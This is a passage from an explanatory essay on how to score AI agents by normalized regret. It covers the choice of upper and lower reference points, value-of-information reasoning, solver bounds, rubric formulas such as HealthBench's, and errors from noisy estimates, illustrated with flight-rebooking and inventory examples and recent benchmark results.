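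Deb and Krishnan work through one of their fifty fixed sequences of events, which they call seed 1. The top-up rule cost $9,101 and the upper reference $6,932. Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539, so its score was

(9101 − 8539) / (9101 − 6932) = 562/2169 = 0.26

Claude Sonnet 5 achieved about a quarter of the gain available from reading the symptoms well. On this seed, the port was congested for eight weeks while demand rose. Claude Sonnet 5 noticed the congestion in week 16 and skipped that week's sea order. Later it stopped ordering by sea because it counted 104 delayed units as stock on the way, and its shelves were empty for four weeks. The upper reference kept placing modest orders, which arrived once the port cleared.

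In runs completed in July 2026, four models played all fifty seeds. Another language model read their written reasons and recorded which troubles they named.

| Model | Hidden failures named | Average delay in naming them | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 weeks | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 weeks | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 weeks | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 weeks | −0.23 |

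All four models identified 84–88% of the failures, but their scores ranged from 0.62 to −0.23. The two that scored below the top-up rule identified the failures slightly sooner. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored −1.45 on one seed. It correctly identified a two-week canal closure, but then locked in freight rates for four weeks, flew in units and ordered 80 more when demand was about 20 a week.

The upper reference gets the same reports as the models, so most of the shortfall has to come from what the models did with those reports. If the reference had known the hidden states, these low scores might have reflected only the models' ignorance. Some of the shortfall probably comes from poor estimates of the congestion rather than the choice of action, since naming a problem is easier than judging how long it will last. In week 16, for example, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote that it hoped conditions would soon ease.

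The program still calculates with the true probabilities and typical values of the hidden processes, while the models get only a description in words. A score of 1 therefore requires some knowledge the models did not have, which makes the test somewhat harsh.

Even so, 33 of the 196 runs with a usable score came out above 1. Deb and Krishnan explain that the program is built to do best on average, so a model can beat it on a particular sequence. For example, a model that overstocks for no good reason will score well if demand happens to surge. The program is also not a true optimum, because it chooses from a short menu of actions and never buys the $30 briefing or the $25 audit, which reveal the state of the canal and of the supplier. The models can buy both. A score above 1 can therefore come from luck or from an action missing from the evaluator's list, and only an average over many runs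 can separate the two.

### What each reference is for

Add a third seat to the storm example, one that arrives 8 hours late whichever airport closes. It is now the informed best, although it is never the hindsight best. An assistant that gambles on one of the other connections still averages 9 hours late, and its 5 hours of regret against hindsight split into two parts:

(hindsight best − achieved) = (hindsight best − informed best) + (informed best − achieved)

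Of the 5 hours lost, 4 come from not knowing the storm's path, and no choice among the three seats could have saved them. The other hour comes from gambling. So the informed best is the right reference for judging the assistant's decision, and the gap between it and the hindsight best measures the time lost to missing information. An airline might use that gap to decide whether to pay for better forecasts. If it chose between assistants by how often they picked the seat that was best in hindsight, it would favour gamblers, because the safe seat is never the best in hindsight.

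In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) evaluate a system that decides whether an agent should re-check a stored fact, such as a delivery address, before acting on it. Until the agent checks, it can't tell whether the address has changed, so any policy must begin the same way in both cases. They use the hidden truth to audit their test cases, but measure regret against a planner that has only the agent's information.

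However, that planner also uses the tested system's own estimates of how likely each fact is to be wrong. A system with bad estimates can therefore have no regret if its choices fit them. *STOCKTAKE* has the opposite bias because its reference uses the true probabilities. For scoring helpfulness, it seems best to base the reference on the evidence available to the assistant and a sensible reading of it. If the assistant had the forecast that is right 80% of the time and ignored it, the informed best is still 6 hours late.

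The value of missing information also doesn't predict how much this particular assistant would gain from having it. When Alzahrani gave the investment agent perfect knowledge of the market's hidden states, such as crises, its risk-adjusted return changed by 0.04 ± 0.15, indistinguishable from zero, even though a policy able to use that knowledge gains from it. The agent's return simulator reproduced only 29% of the difference in average returns between good spells and crises, so most of the information did not affect its final choice.

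### An assistant that could have asked or looked

The informed best seems to reward laziness. An assistant that never checks anything knows very little, and if the informed best is chosen using only what the assistant knows, the assistant loses no points for its ignorance.

We can fix this by letting the reference use the inquiries in the action set. The reference starts from the information the assistant had at the outset, and each question or lookup counts against it as much as it would against the assistant. Suppose the assistant could have learned the storm's path by ringing the airports, which would have delayed the traveller by one more hour. The best course is then to ring before booking, and the traveller arrives 5 hours late. With the gambling assistant, the traveller still arrives 9 hours late on average, which now compares with the reference as follows.

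| What the reference may do | Its average lateness | Cost of missing information | Regret of the gambling assistant | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Book, knowing only the odds | 8 hours | 4 hours | 1 hour | 15/16 = 0.94 |
| Ring the airports, then book | 5 hours | 1 hour | 4 hours | 15/19 = 0.79 |
| Book, knowing the storm's path | 4 hours | none | 5 hours | 15/20 = 0.75 |

If the assistant could have rung, it is responsible for three of the hours excused in the top row. If ringing would have taken 5 hours, the assistant would have been right not to ring, and the top row would apply again.

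*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns this reasoning into a rule for agents. The value of a question is the expected value of the best action after the answer, minus the value of the best action now. The agent asks the question when that value exceeds the burden of asking. Here the answer is worth 8 − 4 = 4 hours and asking takes 1 hour, so the agent should ask. Agents that followed the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 test conditions, which included choosing flights for users with unstated preferences.

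If inquiry counts as an action, an assistant also loses points for asking too much. In a controlled test with 2,000 cases, Wang and colleagues added the losses from bad decisions to a weighted penalty for checking. The total averaged 0.68 for an agent that never checked, 0.89 for one that always checked, and 0.38 for the informed planner. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a question often adds nothing when the user can easily correct a mistake afterwards. By this logic, an assistant should ask more before buying a non-refundable ticket than before making a booking the traveller can cancel for free.

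*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests four models on 43 planning tasks in which a simulated human operator knows facts missing from the records, such as that one vehicle must be back by 10:00. A plan's loss runs from 0 for the best possible plan to 1 for one that nobody could carry out. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, had an average loss of 0.03 when told every fact and 0.60 when it had to ask the operator for the missing ones. Scoring the assistant against the best plan it could have made with only the facts it had gathered could hide most of that difference.

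The model isn't to blame for all of the 0.57, because the comparison assumes it knew every fact without asking. The operator sends at most 15 messages and answers only questions about specific objects, so even an ideal questioner might miss something. But the models clearly asked poorly. Tang and colleagues paired many of the important facts with a similar-sounding fact that made no difference to the best plan. The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of those that did not.

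A fact can affect the result without being worth asking about. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best recipe unchanged, so the assistant can choose that recipe without knowing the price. Other facts matter only once the agent knows more. A 25-minute limit on ride times makes no difference to an agent that knows only the records, but once the agent has learned the other facts, not knowing the limit can lower its score by 0.14.

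The upper reference therefore has to account for the value of asking questions in combination. In one setting, the system built by Wang and colleagues let through only 17% of the safe actions when it estimated the value of each check separately, but all of them when it also considered pairs of checks. An upper reference that valued checks one at a time would be too low, and an assistant would not be penalized for missing facts that two easy questions could have uncovered.

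## Estimating the best achievable result

Once the evaluator has decided which actions and information count as available to the assistant, the upper reference is a definite number, but the evaluator still has to estimate it. The flight example assumed that the best rebooking arrives 4 hours late. In practice, an evaluator might check every itinerary, ask a travel agent, or use the best booking any assistant has made, and each method could give a different answer.

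The methods become less exact as tasks become more open-ended. In their study of a program that directs several AI agents with hidden preferences, Shi and colleagues needed three kinds of upper reference:

| Task | What the program can choose | What sets the payoff | Upper reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paying into a common pot | 125 joint assignments | a fixed table | the best of all 125 |
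| Agreeing on a pub, or haggling over a price | a short menu | a known formula | the best item on the menu |
| Open conversation | any text | ratings by a language model | the best-rated of five runs |

### Searching and solving

The most exact method, full enumeration, is to calculate the utility of every action and take the highest. In the common-pot game, three players each receive one of five contribution levels, which gives 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 joint assignments. A language model rated in advance how satisfied each player would be with each assignment under each of four possible personas, 1,500 ratings in all. The reference program receives the players' true personas and picks the assignment with the highest total rating. The game's payoffs are these same ratings plus a little random noise, so no other assignment can do better on average.

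Enumeration soon becomes impractical. With ten players, the same game would have nearly ten million joint assignments.

An exact search can also maximize the wrong quantity. In the haggling game, Shi and colleagues first used the deal with the highest combined payoff for buyer and seller as the reference, but they scored each method by the payoff of the players it controlled. Because the price only moves money between buyer and seller, a method could beat the reference by negotiating a better price for its own side. Shi and colleagues ran the search again on the controlled players' payoff, and no method exceeded the new reference. An evaluator would make the same mistake by using the cheapest itinerary as the reference and then scoring assistants by how late the traveler arrives.

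Optimization solvers can handle problems with far too many plans to check one by one. A solver tracks the value of the best plan it has found so far and an upper limit on the value of any plan. It gets the upper limit by solving an easier version of the problem with some constraints removed. Every real plan is also allowed in the easier version, so none can beat the best result there. The solver splits the problem into cases and discards any case whose easier version has no better result than the plan it already has. As it does this, the two values move closer together. If they meet, the solver has proved that its plan is the best. If time runs out first, the best result lies between them, which also puts upper and lower limits on the headroom.

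Suppose a solver has found an itinerary that arrives 4 hours late and has shown that no itinerary could arrive less than 2 hours late, even if sold-out flights still had seats. The headroom is then between 20 and 22 hours. The 9-hour booking scores between 15/22 = 0.68 and 15/20 = 0.75, and the evaluator should report that interval.

Tang and colleagues ran into this in their planning tasks with missing facts. Their solver proved the best plan for 17 of the 19 largest tasks but did not finish on the other two. For those two they score plans against the best known solution, and they give the value of each missing fact as an interval. When the plan can be carried out and the aim is to minimize cost, its loss is

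loss = (cost of the plan − lowest possible cost) / |lowest possible cost|

with a cap of 1. (This divides by the best cost instead of the headroom, so it differs from normalized regret.) On the two unfinished tasks, each of the four models had an average loss of about 0.01 when told every fact. If the true lowest cost were, say, 5% below the best known one, those losses would really be about 0.06. That is still small, so the unfinished proofs matter little here.

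A solver's answer depends on how accurately the problem is described. Omitting a rule, such as a minimum connection time, makes the reference too high. The solver may also have more time than the assistant. Tang and colleagues limited the tested models' solver runs to five minutes, less than they allowed for finding the references, so some of the loss on large tasks may come from the shorter limit.

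When the real situation is too complicated for a solver, the evaluator can plan with a simplified model. The planning program in RegretBench and the stock-ordering program in *STOCKTAKE* work this way. Shi and colleagues do something similar with a simulated ride-hailing service, in which eight drivers accept or decline trips according to hidden rules. The reference program is given each driver's rules and assigns trips for a series of saved moments, each with its own queue of requests. Its utility was 38.9, compared with 11.1 for a program with no information about the drivers and 27.6 for one that learned from their responses. With the uninformed program as the lower reference, the learning program scores (27.6 − 11.1) / (38.9 − 11.1) = 0.59.

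As a simplification, the saved moments are fixed, so sending a driver across town now doesn't affect who is free later. The reference is therefore the best only when each decision is treated separately, and a dispatcher who planned ahead might do better over a real shift.

When using any simplified model, the evaluator should run the resulting plan in the actual test and use that result. The model's predicted value may be impossible to achieve, because the model may leave out delays or refusals. A result from the actual test is achievable but may fall short of the best, which is one reason some runs in *STOCKTAKE* scored above 1.

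### Samples, records and experts

For open conversation, where an exact search is impossible, Shi and colleagues gave a language model the other speaker's true persona, ran each conversation five times and kept the run that a language-model judge rated highest. These runs averaged 3.54. Single runs with the same inside knowledge did no better on average than the ordinary methods, which averaged between 2.99 and 3.11, so the gain of roughly half a point came from making five attempts and keeping the best. Some of the five conversations were probably better than others, but the judge may also have overrated the run it ranked highest, and the ratings don't show how much each contributed to the gain.

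Five runs can also miss a good action that the model rarely proposes. The evaluator needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing an action that the model proposes in one run out of ten.

The easiest reference to obtain is the best result from any tested system, because the evaluator already has the data. Zhao and Li (2026), in *To Optimize or Not to Optimize*, compare 23 ways of preparing the input to an AI agent, such as rewriting the request or adding retrieved documents. In one part of the study, they tested five of these methods and the unchanged input on the same tasks, and used the highest of the six scores on each task as the upper reference.

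Luck inflates this reference. Suppose each of the six options succeeds on any task with a probability of 0.3, purely by chance. No way of choosing among them can succeed more than 30% of the time, but at least one of the six succeeds on 1 − 0.7⁶ = 88% of tasks. The effect is smaller in practice because all six tend to fail on the same hard tasks. Zhao and Li found a large gap between their reference and the best single method, yet using one method throughout could match or beat programs trained to choose a method for each task. This would be expected if part of the gap was luck, although the programs may also have lacked the information they needed to choose well.

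The best recorded result also depends on which assistants have been tested. If the best booking so far arrives 6 hours late, the booking that arrives 9 hours late scores 15/18 = 0.83. When another assistant finds the flight that arrives 4 hours late, the same booking's score falls to 0.75.

Human experts are an obvious alternative. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OPT-BENCH*, test whether AI agents can improve a solution over repeated attempts. There are 20 machine-learning tasks from Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions, and ten classic puzzles such as finding a short route through many cities. The score is

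(agent's result − starting result) / (expert's result − starting result)

where the starting result comes from a solution that works but is mediocre. The expert's result on a Kaggle task is that of a gold-medal entry. The highest average on these tasks was 0.65, by o3-mini, a model from early 2025.

An expert reference can be too high or too low. Kaggle competitors typically have weeks or months, while the agents had at most 20 rounds of revision on a small computer, so it may have been impossible for any agent to win a gold medal under those limits. On the puzzles, the reference may be too low because Li and colleagues replace the human expert with rule-of-thumb programs. One example is simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a solution and accepts fewer and fewer harmful ones over time. They note that this reference differs from the true optimum an industrial solver might find.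 It is reasonable for comparing agents with human-style reasoning, but a better solution may exist even when an agent scores 1.

### Rubrics

A rubric lists criteria with points attached. The positive points add up to the maximum score and the negative points to the minimum, so a rubric provides both ends of a scale without anyone having to find the best or worst answer.

The best-known example is HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical conversations. Physicians wrote the criteria for each conversation, and each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. The score is

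score = points awarded / sum of the positive points

where the points awarded include any penalties. Penalties reduce the top of the fraction but don't affect the bottom, so a conversation can score below 0. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), the official procedure averages the conversations first and clips only the average to between 0 and 1. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) instead clips each response. The first account is probably right, since *InclusionMed* (2026) describes the same order for the later HealthBench Professional, and so do Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a test of legal and financial advice that follows HealthBench's formula.

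Raising negative scores to 0 before averaging can give a higher result than doing so after. An assistant that scores 0.6 in one conversation and −0.4 in another averages 0.1, but it averages 0.3 if the evaluator first raises the −0.4 to 0.

Later professional rubrics differ on whether a score can fall below 0. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a test of Saudi dialect and culture, keeps negative scores because an answer that is wrong and adds fabrications is worse than an unhelpful one. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), on summaries of clinical evidence, raises every negative score to 0. It subtracts 6 points for a fabricated citation, more than the 5 an answer can earn for getting both the direction and the size of an effect right. *NPCBench* (2026), on a cancer of the upper throat, offers 10 positive points per question, subtracts 2 for each major error and 1 for each minor one, and also has a minimum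 score of 0. On the last two tests, further errors don't lower a score that has already reached 0.

*WHBench* (2026), on women's health, divides by the full range from minimum to maximum. Raw scores run from −58 to 92, and the final score is (raw score + 58)/150, so a raw score of 0 becomes 39%.

Suppose a rubric for the rebooking assistant has 20 positive points and 30 penalty points. A reply earns 12 points and loses 15, for a total of −3. The table compares this reply with one that meets no criteria, positive or negative.

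| Method | Where it applies | The reply | Meets no criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Divide by the positive points | HealthBench, *PRBench* and *Beyond Fluency*, for single answers | −3/20 = −0.15 | 0 |
| The same, but raise negative scores to 0 | *EvidenceAgentBench*, *NPCBench* | 0 | 0 |
| Divide by the full range | *WHBench* | 27/50 = 0.54 | 30/50 = 0.60 |

One clear advantage of dividing by the full range is that the wording of a criterion matters less. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reproduces three HealthBench criteria for a user whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. Two are worth +9 and +6. The third subtracts 5 points from a reply that fails to suggest professional help if symptoms such as tingling get worse. With only these three criteria, a reply that meets the first two but omits this suggestion scores (15 − 5)/15 = 0.67. If the third criterion instead awarded 5 points for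 including the suggestion, the same reply would score 15/20 = 0.75. Dividing by the full range gives 0.75 under either wording.

Akyürek and colleagues give this as a reason for dividing by the full range when they compare categories of criteria. Another reason is that, for some questions, all the criteria in a category may be negative, which leaves no positive points to divide by. For their main scores they keep HealthBench's formula, and they ask criteria writers to describe something present in the answer instead of something missing from it. *EvidenceAgentBench* includes a related check, in which a judge receives an empty answer and must find that it meets no criterion. The neck-pain rubric would fail this check, because an empty reply omits the warning and loses 5 points.

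Neither formula shows that the maximum is achievable. In late 2025, the best models scored about 0.5 on PRBench. Independent experts agreed with 93.9% of its criteria, but they judged each criterion separately, and nobody had to write an answer that met them all. Criteria can conflict with each other or with a limit on length. HealthBench Professional adjusts scores for length, so an answer long enough to cover everything might lose points.

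The maximum can also be too low, because an answer gets no credit for help that the criteria don't cover. With the other methods, a score above 1 would reveal this mistake, but a rubric score can never exceed 1.

One way to check a rubric is to use it to score good answers from experts, or the best of many samples. If the best answer anyone can produce earns 16 of the 20 points, a reply that earns 12 has achieved 12/16 = 0.75 of what is known to be possible, and the rubric's score of 12/20 = 0.60 is too low.

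### Two opposite errors

The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Suppose ten actions each have a true value of 0, and the evaluator measures each once with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. The chance that a given measurement exceeds 1.5 is about 7%, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is 1 − 0.933¹⁰, or about 50%. On average, the highest of the ten measurements is 1.54 too high. This error grows slowly with the number of actions, from 1.16 for five to 2.51 for a hundred.

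In the flight example, suppose ten itineraries would each arrive 9 hours late on average, and the evaluator uses simulations to estimate how late each would be. If the errors in these estimates have a standard deviation of 2 hours, the lowest estimate will be about 9 − 2 × 1.54 = 5.9 hours. An assistant that books any of the ten makes no mistake, but it scores only 15/18.1 = 0.83.

Averaging four measurements of each action halves the noise, which reduces the overstatement from 1.54 to 0.77. A better remedy is to use the first set of runs only to pick the action that looks best, then run that action again and estimate its value from the new results alone. The noise that made the action look best in the first runs does not carry over to the new ones. For the ten equal actions, the expected value of the new measurement is therefore 0, their true value.

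The new measurement can be too low if the actions really do differ, because the first round sometimes picks the wrong one. In general,

average of the highest first estimate ≥ value of the truly best action ≥ average value of the action chosen

The first inequality holds because picking the highest estimate after seeing them all does at least as well as picking an action in advance. The second holds because no chosen action can be better than the best one. An evaluator who reports both the winning estimate and the new measurement therefore has figures that, on average, lie on either side of the best result among the actions tried.

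If the reference is a particular text, such as the best of five written replies, a fresh judge can rate the same text again. If the reference is a policy, the evaluator has to run the policy again from the start, because a single conversation may have gone well only because the other speaker happened to be agreeable.

An incomplete search causes the opposite error. If the best flight the evaluator finds arrives 10 hours late, the booking that arrives 9 hours late scores 15/14 = 1.07, and a score above 1 is at least a warning. But if the best flight found arrives 6 hours late, the booking scores a plausible 0.83, and nobody notices that the true score is 0.75. So the upper reference can be wrong even when no score exceeds 1, especially if every tested assistant is weak.

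The two errors can also cancel out. Five noisy runs of an open conversation may miss the best approach and overstate the value of the one they find. An evaluator should not count on this, because the overestimate grows with measurement noise, while the underestimate grows with the number of good actions the search misses.

### How much an error changes the score

Let x be the assistant's result, L the lower reference, U the upper reference and H = U − L the headroom. The score is s = (x − L)/(U − L). With x and L fixed, its rate of change as U changes is

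ds/dU = −(x − L)/(U − L)² = −s/H

For the 9-hour booking, s = 0.75 and H = 20 hours, so each hour of improvement in the best result lowers the score by about 0.75/20 = 0.0375. If the best flight arrives 2 hours late instead of 4, the formula gives a score of 0.75 − 0.075 = 0.675. The exact answer is 15/22 ≈ 0.682, which differs slightly because the rate changes as the headroom grows. The exact rule is better for larger errors. Under that rule, the true score equals the reported score multiplied by the assumed headroom and divided by the true headroom.

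The error therefore depends on how large the mistake is compared with the headroom. On a task with only 4 hours of headroom, the same 2-hour mistake would turn a score of 0.75 into 0.50. The error is also larger for higher scores. A nearly perfect assistant's score drops the most, while an assistant that did no better than the lower reference scores 0 whatever the upper reference is.

Like the choice of action set, such an error can change how two assistants rank on their averages over several tasks, but not how they rank on a single task. The ratio of their scores on a single task also stays the same. For example, a second assistant whose traveller arrives 14 hours late scores 10/20 = 0.50 with the original reference and 10/22 = 0.45 with the corrected one, and the first assistant's score is 1.5 times as high in both cases.

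### When nobody can find the best

For some problems, no efficient method can guarantee a result close to the best. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues study a person and an assistant who share a goal and interact over many rounds. The person observes the state of the world, but the assistant observes only the person's actions. The upper reference is the pair of policies that would have done best over those rounds.

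Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient learning methods that are guaranteed to achieve almost 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of this reference. The total shortfall from that fraction over T rounds grows at most in proportion to T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round approaches zero as T increases. They also prove that guaranteeing any higher fraction is computationally intractable.

The same difficulty can arise without any learning, for an evaluator who already knows everything about the game. Suppose there are a hundred possible states and the person has only three actions. The assistant can then tell apart only three situations, so it needs only three responses, and the pair must agree on the three that together serve the hundred states best. A special case of this is the maximum coverage problem, which is to pick a few sets that together cover as many items as possible. For that problem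 too, no efficient method can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e of the best coverage, assuming that P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe.

So in the worst case, an upper reference from an efficient method could be as low as 63% of the true best. If the lower reference is 0, an assistant that matches this upper reference would score 1 when its true score is 0.63. But the worst case may be rare. A small game can be fully enumerated, and the solver used by Tang and colleagues proved which plan was best for most of their large tasks, even though such problems are hard in general. The evaluator still can't be sure in advance that a method will find the best result, which makes a solver's bound on the particular task more useful.

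Expert references have a different limit, because AI systems now surpass some of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well a model designs experiments on eight AI research tasks while a separate coding agent carries them out. A deliberately weak submission scores 0, and the best expert attempt scores 1. At least two of 24 recruited experts attempted each task. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, exceeded the experts and used computing time an estimated 2.3 times as efficiently (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

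Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks on which the best achievable result is far beyond what experts can do, so that the test would still be useful after models overtook people. A score of 1.5 means that the model improved on the weak submission 1.5 times as much as the expert did, but it does not show how much improvement was possible. If the theoretical limit were 5 on this scale, the expert would have achieved 20% of the possible improvement and the model 30%.

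Their efficiency measure has a similar limit. It compares the computing time the model and the expert needed to reach the same result, so improvement beyond the expert's final result doesn't count. Jaffe and Sherburn partly address this by comparing the newest models with a strong earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, and then converting the ratio back into human terms.

A flight-booking assistant might be scored against a human travel agent's best itinerary, which arrives 6 hours late. If the assistant finds a flight that arrives 4 hours late, it scores 20/18 = 1.11. The evaluator can keep the travel agent's result as a separate comparison but should move the upper reference to 4 hours, which is now known to be achievable. If a solver has also shown that no flight can arrive less than 2 hours late, the true best is between 2 and 4 hours late.

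## Choosing the zero point: the worst action, doing nothing or a simple rule

The evaluator also has to choose which result scores 0, and this choice matters as much as the upper reference. The zero point depends on what the evaluator wants to compare the assistant with, whereas the best result is a fact about the task, though it may be hard to find out.

### The case for the worst action

Computer scientists have faced this choice when rating programs that find approximate solutions to hard problems. The usual rating divides the value of the program's solution by the value of the best one. Demange and Paschos (1996), in *On an approximation measure founded on the links between optimization and polynomial approximation theory*, argued for a rating that also uses the worst solution:

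differential ratio = (worst − achieved) / (worst − best)

This is the range score, and Turner's proportional regret is one minus it. According to *Differential approximation* (Ausiello and Paschos, 2005), the ratio dates from 1977, and Demange and Paschos argued for it from first principles. They required that better solutions get better ratings, and that rescaling the values or adding a constant to them leave the ratings unchanged.

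The differential ratio meets the second requirement because the constant and the scale factor cancel. Let w, x and b be the worst, achieved and best values, and let every value v become av + c, where a is not zero. Then

[(aw + c) − (ax + c)] / [(aw + c) − (ab + c)] = a(w − x) / a(w − b) = (w − x) / (w − b)

A negative a turns costs into utilities, so the evaluator can use either.

No rating based only on the achieved and best values can meet both requirements. If the best booking arrives 4 hours late, multiplying every lateness by 3.8 and subtracting 11.2 leaves the best at 4 but turns 9 into 23. A rating that ignores such changes must therefore treat bookings that arrive 9 and 23 hours late as equally good. The same kind of change can turn any shortfall into any other, so the rating could show only whether a solution was the best. Adding a third value, the lateness from doing nothing, solves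 the problem because it changes too. It goes from 24 to 80, so the 9-hour booking scores (24 − 9)/(24 − 4) = 0.75 before the change and (80 − 23)/(80 − 4) = 0.75 after it.

In *Asymptotic differential approximation ratio*, Demange and Paschos (1999) illustrate the fault in the usual rating with two problems about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. The first is to find the smallest vertex cover, a set of points that includes at least one end of every line. The second is to find the largest independent set, a set of points with no line between any two of them. The points outside a vertex cover always form an independent set, because a line between two of them would have neither end in the cover. Any method that solves one problem therefore solves the other.

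Suppose a graph has 100 points, its smallest cover has 50, and a program finds a cover of 90. That cover is 90/50 = 1.8 times the smallest size, which is within the factor of 2 that a well-known simple method guarantees. The other 10 points form an independent set, and the largest independent set has 50, so the same result scores 10/50 = 0.2 on the independent set problem. The differential ratio is 0.2 on both problems. The worst cover contains all 100 points, which gives (100 − 90)/(100 − 50), and the worst independent set is empty, which gives (0 − 10)/(0 − 50).

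The factor of 2 is also a weak guarantee for most graphs. Ausiello and Paschos point out that the smallest cover of almost any graph contains at least half the points, so even the worst answer, taking every point, is usually at most twice as large as the smallest.

Invariance is a reason to have some lower reference, but not the worst action in particular, since doing nothing would have worked as well. The worst action has the advantage that the task determines it, as it determines the best one, so nobody has to pick a default. Every score also falls between 0 and 1 and can be read as a probability. The 9-hour booking scores 63/68 = 0.93, and a gamble with a 63/68 chance of the best booking and a 5/68 chance of the worst action would also make the traveller 9 hours late on average.

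However, the worst solution can be as hard to find as the best. In the travelling-salesman problem, the best solution is the shortest round trip through a set of cities and the worst is the longest, which is also hard to find. Even a small change in the rules can make the worst solution hard to find. The worst independent set is normally the empty one, but if a set counts only when no other point can be added to it, finding the smallest such set is hard.

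Ausiello and Paschos describe one remedy, which replaces the worst solution's value with one that is easy to calculate and certainly no better. This raises the score. If an evaluator could show only that no action would make the traveller more than 100 hours late, the booking would score 91/96 = 0.95.

### Why ordinary answers crowd near 1

With the worst action as the zero, doing nothing scores 48/68 = 0.71, although it gives the traveller no help. Suppose the assistant gains access to the traveller's documents and could send the passport away for renewal, which would make the traveller 720 hours late. This becomes the new worst action, so the booking scores 711/716 = 0.99 and doing nothing scores 696/716 = 0.97.

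A capable agent can nearly always do great damage, so on a scale that starts from the worst action, almost every ordinary answer scores near the top. The assistant's regret is still 5 hours, but the evaluator now divides it by a headroom of 716 hours instead of 68. The 15-hour difference between the booking and doing nothing falls from 0.22 points to 0.02, which measurement noise could easily hide. When the evaluator averages over many tasks, an hour saved also counts least on the tasks where the assistant could have done the most harm.

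Graph colouring shows the same effect. The aim is to colour a graph's points so that no line joins two points of the same colour, using as few colours as possible. Under a standard assumption, no efficient method can guarantee an answer close to the best by the usual rating. Yet Ausiello and Paschos report a method with a guaranteed differential ratio of 289/360, or about 0.80. The worst solution gives every point its own colour, so if a graph has 1,000 points and needs only 10 colours, a method could use 205 colours and still score about 0.80.

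Crowding is less of a problem when the list of actions is short and contains no disasters. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tests how language models decide when to rely on, check or help an imperfect partner. Each of the 324 scenarios has three decisions, with about four options each. The rules and costs are explicit, so a program can calculate the expected cost of every option. In one scenario, six of the seven models chose to pay 0.30 to test a source, although the test would reduce the team's expected losses by only 0.046.

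Chu and Huang divide the regret of each choice by the difference between the best and worst options available for that decision, and leave out decisions where all options are equal. The range score is one minus this normalized regret.

| Model | Decisions correct | Average range score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 0.998 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 0.963 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 0.970 |
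| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 0.988 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 0.933 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 0.948 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 0.920 |

Even with so few options, every model scores at least 0.92, while the share of scenarios in which a model got all three decisions right ranges from 56.5% to 96.9%. The scores are high partly because most choices were exactly right and scored 1. Unlike the accuracy figures, the range scores still reflect how serious the mistakes were. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made more mistakes than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but they were much less serious. Its normalized regret was 1.2%, compared with 3.7% for Gemini, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. An evaluator who can calculate the value of every action can therefore accept some crowding of scores near 1.

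An evaluator could also leave disasters off the list and use the worst *reasonable* action as the zero. An assistant that caused a disaster would then score below 0. But somebody would have to decide what is reasonable, which gives up the main advantage of using the worst action.

### Doing nothing

The alternatives to using the worst action as the zero point are all results that somebody might actually have got. To compare them, suppose that the traveller alone would have found a seat and arrived 12 hours late, and that the simple rule "accept the airline's first offer" leads to a delay of 10 hours. A random choice is equally likely to pick any of five actions, which lead to delays of 4, 9, 14, 24 and 72 hours.

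| Lower reference | Its delay | Score of the 9-hour booking | What a score below 0 means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst action | 72 hours | 0.93 | The list left out something worse |
| Doing nothing | 24 hours | 0.75 | The assistant did harm |
| Traveller alone | 12 hours | 0.38 | The traveller would have done better alone |
| Random choice | 24.6 hours | 0.76 | The assistant chose worse than chance |
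| Simple rule | 10 hours | 0.17 | The rule would have been a better assistant |
| Better of traveller or assistant alone | 9 hours | 0 | The two did worse together than one of them would have alone |

When the assistant does nothing, other people and systems still act. The traveller might arrive 24 hours late because the airline automatically rebooks passengers on the next day's flight. If the airline slowed this rebooking so that passengers who waited for it arrived 48 hours late, its assistant's score would rise from 0.75 to 39/44, or about 0.89. An evaluator should therefore be careful when the company being tested also controls what happens if its assistant does nothing.

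An agent that does nothing can score surprisingly well, so its score is worth measuring. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent which returns immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench and 6% of the retail ones. In some of these tasks, a user wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and the grading mainly checks that the agent left the database unchanged. An agent that passed 69% of the airline tasks would achieve only half of the possible improvement over doing nothing, since (69 − 38)/(100 − 38) = 0.5.

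With this zero, scores have no lower limit. The 72-hour blunder scores (24 − 72)/20 = −2.4 and the 720-hour one scores −34.8. A few such scores can dominate an average, and some evaluators raise negative scores to 0. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) do this in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, in a test where language models order stock for a seller who starts with none. They divide the profit by the revenue from meeting all demand with no stock left over. A model that never ordered anything would make no profit, so doing nothing scores 0. They explain that large losses could otherwise produce scores such as −100.

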